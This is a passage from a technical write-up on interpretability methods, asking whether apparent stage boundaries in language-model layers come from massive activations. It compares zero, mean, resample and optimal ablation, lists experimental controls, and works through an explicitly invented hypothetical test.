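Wu and colleagues also applied the logit lens to both models. The variable-width model gave the correct next token a higher probability through much of the network. Its lens predictions changed more gradually across the middle layers and then rapidly in the last ones. Lens predictions can therefore change rapidly in late layers even in a model that avoids the entropy collapse and predicts slightly better than its standard counterpart.

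The architecture itself could shape this lens profile. The output matrix reads 1,600 coordinates, but only 480 of them can change at the narrowest layer, so predictions should change slowly there. As the layers widen, more coordinates can change, so predictions could change faster near the end. Wu and colleagues trained smaller versions with the narrowest layer at other depths. Running the logit lens on those models would show whether the rapid change moves with the point where the layers begin to widen.

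## What each pattern of results shows about a boundary

Judging a boundary takes both an edit to the recording and an edit to the running model, and most studies ran only one.

| Study and model | Reading | Large values suspected | Edit | Boundary afterwards | Model afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belrose and colleagues, Pythia 12B | covariance similarity | two outlier dimensions | deletion from the recording | gone | no test |
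| Nguyen and colleagues, ResNet-164 | CKA | a few dominant images | omission from the calculation | gone | no edit; networks trained to avoid blocks kept their accuracy |
| Timkey and van Schijndel, XLNet | mean cosine similarity | rogue dimensions | deletion from the recording | mostly gone | zeroing in the last layer barely changed predictions |
| Delisle and Tan, Pythia-1.4B | features shared between training runs | first principal component | deletion from the recording | contrast between layers 12 and 23 gone | loss up by 0.22 in the smaller Pythia-160M |
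| Beshkov and Malthe-Sørenssen, ESM2 | effective dimension | boundary tokens | omission from the calculation | still there | no test |
| Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues, Llama 3 8B | matrix entropy | massive activation at the start token | skipping one feed-forward update to that token | mostly gone | no loss reported |
| *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Retrofitted Llama | stages in attention and entropy | massive activations | zeroing one feed-forward output | stages unlike ordinary Llama's | no loss reported |
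| Sun, Chen and colleagues, LLaMA2-7B | none | four massive activations | zeroing; mean replacement | no reading | collapse with zeros, no change with means |

No row includes both a repeated reading and the model's performance under the same edit to the running model. LLaMA2-7B has a clear performance result but no repeated reading, and Llama 3 8B has only the repeated reading.

### Four patterns

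A complete set of results would usually fit one of four patterns.

| Boundary after a measurement-only edit | Result of editing the running model | Source of the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| vanishes | zeroing is harmless | the readout |
| vanishes | zeroing is ruinous, mean-ablation is harmless | a constant that the model needs |
| remains | boundary vanishes under mean-ablation | variation in the large values from text to text |
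| remains | boundary remains under every edit | something other than the large values |

#### The boundary vanishes and zeroing is harmless

A measurement-only edit leaves all other numbers as the model computed them. If the boundary vanishes, the readout shows no sharp change in the remaining numbers. The deleted values might still matter for the model's predictions, like the coordinate in Gemma-2-2B that is large on words such as "ATP". Zeroing them in the model tests this. If the model predicts equally well without them, the boundary is a readout artifact.

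This holds only for the kind of text used to measure the loss, and only if the edit covers every layer where the values could matter. In XLNet, for example, editing only the last layer did far less harm than editing every layer.

#### The boundary vanishes and the model needs a constant

If mean-ablation is harmless, the model makes little use of how the large values differ between texts. The mean is the same for every text, so it can't contain information about any particular one. The layer at the boundary writes something the model depends on, and later attention blocks may use it, but the boundary isn't evidence that the model processes content differently before and after it.

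Llama-3.1-8B with a BOS token comes close to a complete example. In Delisle and Tan's tests, the dominant component nearly vanished when they left out the first position, and replacing it with position averages while the model ran did almost no harm. But they measured the component's share of the variance near the middle of the network, not on both sides of a boundary.

#### The boundary remains but mean-ablation removes it

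If a boundary remains after the large values are deleted from the recording, it is present in the ordinary values. Mean-ablation removes only the large values' variation between texts, so if the same boundary vanishes under mean-ablation, that variation must have affected the ordinary values through later blocks. It could do this by making the start token attract more attention in some texts than in others.

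An edit can remove a boundary in the ordinary values only if the boundary comes after the edited output. For example, an edit to the output of layer 3 can't change the ordinary values in that output, because the model has already computed them. It could remove a boundary between layers 3 and 4, but not one between layers 2 and 3.

None of the studies in the table found this pattern. Qwen-2.5-7B would be a reasonable model to test, because replacing its dominant component with position averages still raised the loss considerably. However, its large values occur at varying positions, so part of the increase may come from averages that don't fit any token well.

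#### The boundary remains under every edit

A boundary that remains after every edit doesn't depend on the edited values. This removes one objection to saying that it separates two stages, but showing that it does would still require evidence that the layers on either side perform different functions.

If a boundary survives deletion from the recording and mean-ablation but vanishes under zeroing, the constant itself probably changes how the model processes ordinary tokens, perhaps by creating an attention sink. This conclusion holds only if the model still works after zeroing.

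### Why an entropy valley survives mean-ablation

Mean-ablation sets a spike to its average size, so it removes only the spike's variation. In the earlier example of a start token with norm 100, removing variation as small as that of LLaMA2-7B's largest activation would change the entropy by less than 0.001 nats. The valley would therefore survive whether or not the ordinary tokens were compressed, so its survival is not evidence either way.

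If a BOS token comes first, mean-ablation at that token changes nothing, because its hidden state is the same in every text. Where mean replacement did no harm in Owen and colleagues' runs with a BOS token, the result is therefore less informative for models whose massive activations occur only at that token.

Mean-ablation does change some readouts. Usama and Jung's CKA scores compare averages over 128 positions. Averaging would reduce a start-token value's standard deviation of 141, as in LLaMA2-7B, to 1.1. It would reduce an ordinary coordinate's standard deviation from 0.3 at each token to about 0.03 if tokens varied independently. The spike's variation could therefore dominate the CKA score even though its mean cancels, and mean-ablation would remove that variation.

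### What each replacement value estimates

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, compare zero and mean replacement with two alternatives. Resample ablation inserts the value that the component had on another, randomly chosen text. Optimal ablation inserts the constant that does the least damage. If $A(x)$ is a component's normal value on text $x$, and $f(x,a)$ is the model's prediction with that value set to $a$, the optimal constant is

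$$a^*=\arg\min_a\;\mathbb E_x\,\mathcal L\big(f(x,a),\,f(x,A(x))\big),$$

where $\mathcal L$ measures how far the edited prediction is from the original one. Li and Janson find the constant by gradient descent, starting from the mean.

None of the four replacements depends on the current text, so they all remove the component's information about it. Li and Janson call the damage this causes "deletion", and they call the damage a replacement causes by supplying misleading information "spoofing". Suppose a model has to distinguish two inputs and relies entirely on one component to do so. If the model could detect that the component was missing, it would give each answer a probability of 50%, for a loss of 0.69. If it received the component's value from the other input, it would give the wrong answer a probability of 100%, and the loss would be infinite.

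Optimal ablation can't do more damage on average than zero replacement, mean replacement or resampling. Zero and mean replacement also use constants, and optimal ablation uses the constant that gives the lowest average loss. Resampling uses many values, but its average loss can't be lower than the loss from the best single value. Li and Janson therefore attribute any damage beyond what optimal ablation causes to spoofing.

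They tested this on GPT-2-small with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". They ablated the model's 144 attention heads and 12 feed-forward blocks one at a time. The last column gives the loss from optimal ablation as a share of the loss from each method, for the median component.

| Replacement | What the loss estimates | Optimal loss as a share |
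|---|---|---|
| Zero | cost of removing both the constant and the variation | 11.1% |
| Mean | cost of losing the variation, plus any harm from an unsuitable average | 33.0% |
| Resample | cost of losing the variation, plus any harm from another text's value | 17.7% |
| Optimal | cost of losing the variation when the model has the best constant | 100% |

By this account, spoofing caused almost nine tenths of the damage from zeroing a typical component, and about two thirds of the damage from replacing it with its mean. Li and Janson explain that the mean is the best constant if the rest of the model is linear in the component and the loss is a squared error. If the model is nonlinear, the mean can be a poor choice.

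These percentages don't apply to massive activations at the start token. Li and Janson left the initial padding token unedited when they zeroed components, because its state is the same for every text and they regard it as part of the model's structure. Their measure, optimal-ablation loss, can also be close to zero even when a model needs a constant value. In LLaMA2-7B, replacing the massive activations with their means hardly changes performance, so replacing them with optimal constants should do almost no damage either, and the whole collapse under zeroing would count as spoofing.

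Optimal ablation is more useful when mean replacement increases perplexity, as it did in Gemma-3-4B without a BOS token. If a trained constant removes the increase, the pooled mean was a bad replacement. If the increase remains, the model probably uses the variation that the constant removes. Li and Janson caution that a trained constant may bring out mechanisms the model did not previously use for the task.

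Neither resampling nor optimal ablation is a good way to test an entropy valley. Resampling replaces one large value with another, so the valley stays. Optimal ablation inserts a constant, but if normalisation makes the model insensitive to the constant's size, almost any size could be optimal, and the entropy might change for reasons unrelated to the model's performance.

The choice of reference texts also affects what an ablation removes. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) notes that mean and resample ablation delete what varies across the dataset and preserve what is constant. If all the reference texts are maths questions, a coordinate that responds to maths will have a large mean, and mean-ablation will keep much of its signal.

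Zeroing supports a narrower conclusion. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, zeroes groups of heads as a deliberately aggressive test. It treats a large drop in performance only as evidence that the model needs those heads under complete removal. Because zero is an arbitrary value, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* repeats its main zeroing experiments with mean values instead.

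### Controls

The following controls each prevent a different mistake.

One control edits an equal number of ordinary values to test whether the damage is specific to editing the large ones. A second control should move the hidden state as far as the main edit does, but in a random direction. The recorded activations need a similar control, because deleting any few coordinates might flatten a sensitive readout.

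The experimenter should also record the largest activation at every layer after the edit, because the edit may have been harmless only because later layers wrote the large values again. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the blocks between those that write a massive activation and those that cancel it typically contribute values 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the activation. These blocks therefore don't normally rebuild the activation in such models, but they could respond differently once it is missing.

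Some models also write large values deeper in the network. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) examines models that combine ordinary attention with linear attention, which needs less compute. In one example, layer 11 writes a large value at a token, the attention block of layer 12 uses that token as a sink, and an update in layer 12 largely cancels the value. An edit near the start of the network could miss this value.

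Attention sinks need to be measured separately from massive activations. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports the sink and the largest activation separately because earlier work had reduced one without reducing the other. It averages the largest activation over all layers, which works for comparing whole models but could hide a large value that returns at only one depth.

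Mean-ablation requires a separate mean for each position, because otherwise the replacement for a start-token spike will be close to zero. When texts differ in length, only one may reach the last position. The mean there is then that text's own value, and the edit removes nothing. Li and Janson avoid this by pooling all positions beyond the length of the shortest text. The position of the first full stop varies between texts, so the mean for a massive activation there should be taken over first full stops.

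Graded clamping shows what happens between the normal value and zero. Without it, an experimenter might conclude that a model needs the full size of a spike when it needs only a small part. Li and Janson use a formula for partial ablation that can serve this purpose:

$$h\leftarrow\alpha h+(1-\alpha)a.$$

With $a=0$, lowering $\alpha$ from 1 to 0 gradually shrinks the value. Shi and colleagues report that completely removing attention sinks consistently degraded performance, whereas moderate weakening improved overall results. Testing only the extremes would have missed the improvement. Clamping can raise the entropy while barely changing the next block's input.

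Reporting the loss beside each measurement keeps readers from mistaking damage to the model for the disappearance of a stage. Average loss can change little even when some predictions improve and others get worse, so it also helps to measure how far the predictions move from the original ones, as Li and Janson do.

Finally, the experimenter should apply lenses and probes to the edited model twice, first frozen at their original weights and then retrained. A frozen probe can fail because the edit moved the hidden states, even if they still contain the information. When Salfati replaced five Mistral blocks in sequence, the fit of the linear approximations fell from 0.94 to 0.60. A retrained probe can find information that has moved, but its results may not show that the information moved. Retraining has to run to convergence; Whipp found a linear layer whose training had stopped too early.

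The logit lens replaces the updates of all later layers with zero. Li and Janson's alternative replaces the later attention updates with trained constants and keeps the later feed-forward blocks. In GPT-2-XL, its predictions matched the model's better than the tuned lens's did. If a break appears in the logit lens but not in this version, the zeroed updates are a likely cause.

### A hypothetical test

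The readings in this example are invented. A 32-layer model processes texts of 100 tokens without a BOS token. Matrix entropy is 3.5 nats after layer 2, drops to 0.09 after layer 3 and stays there until layer 16. A probe identifies a text's subject from one ordinary token with 62% accuracy after layer 3 and 81% after layer 4. These readings might suggest that a new stage begins around layer 3.

In the recording, two massive activations, averaging 860 and 510, first appear at the start token in the output of layer 3. They give this token a norm of about 1,000, compared with 10 for the other tokens. The experimenter edits the output of layer 3 and repeats the measurements. Each probe in the table is retrained.

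| Edit | Entropy after layer 16 | Largest activation after layer 16 | Probe after layer 4 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.09 | 860 | 81% | 2.00 |
| Deletion from the recording | 3.5 | 860 | 81% | 2.00 |
| Mean-ablation | 0.09 | 860 | 81% | 2.00 |
| Zero-ablation | 3.5 | 4 | 65% | 9.10 |
| Clamping to 5% of the means | 3.3 | 45 | 80% | 2.04 |
| Zeroing two ordinary values | 0.09 | 860 | 81% | 2.00 |

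(The entropies follow from the earlier formula, assuming that the start token is perpendicular to the others and that the ordinary tokens keep their norm and an entropy of 3.5.)

Deleting the two values from the recorded activations makes the entropy the same after layers 2 and 3, so the drop comes from two numbers per text out of about 410,000. Zeroing them while the model runs ruins its predictions, but replacing them with their means does no harm, so the model needs a constant at the start token. The entropy valley also remains under mean-ablation, but this is not further evidence about the boundary, because mean-ablation leaves the spike in place.

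Clamping the values to 43 and 26 is more informative because it almost restores the entropy but turns the start token's hidden state by only about 11 degrees. The loss hardly rises, and later layers don't rebuild the spike. This model can predict text almost normally without the entropy valley, though it still needs the constant, so the valley is not evidence of a stage that the model relies on.

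Deleting the start token's values from the recording can't affect a probe that reads other tokens, so it doesn't test whether the rise in probe accuracy depends on those values. Mean-ablation and clamping do test this, and the rise survives both while the loss stays nearly normal. The rise therefore doesn't depend on the variation in the large values or on most of their size. The lower accuracy after zeroing isn't evidence against this, because zeroing makes the whole model fail.

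Suppose the original probe, with frozen weights, scores 71% in the clamped model, while the retrained probe scores 80%. The gap would mean that the edit shifted the hidden states but left most of the information about the subject in place. An experimenter who used only the frozen probe would overestimate the effect of the large values.

The rise might still depend on the start token's direction, which clamping largely preserves. The experimenter could test this by zeroing the large values in the residual stream while giving later attention blocks the start token's original keys and value vectors. If the loss returned to normal, the experimenter could then zero those keys and value vectors one layer at a time to see whether the rise at layer 4 depends on them.

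If zeroing had left the loss at 2.00 and the spike had not returned, the entropy drop would be a readout artifact and would not reflect a constant the model needs. If mean-ablation had kept the probe at 62% after layer 4, variation in the large values would be the cause of the rise. Replacing the mean with a trained constant could then test whether the mean was merely a poor replacement.
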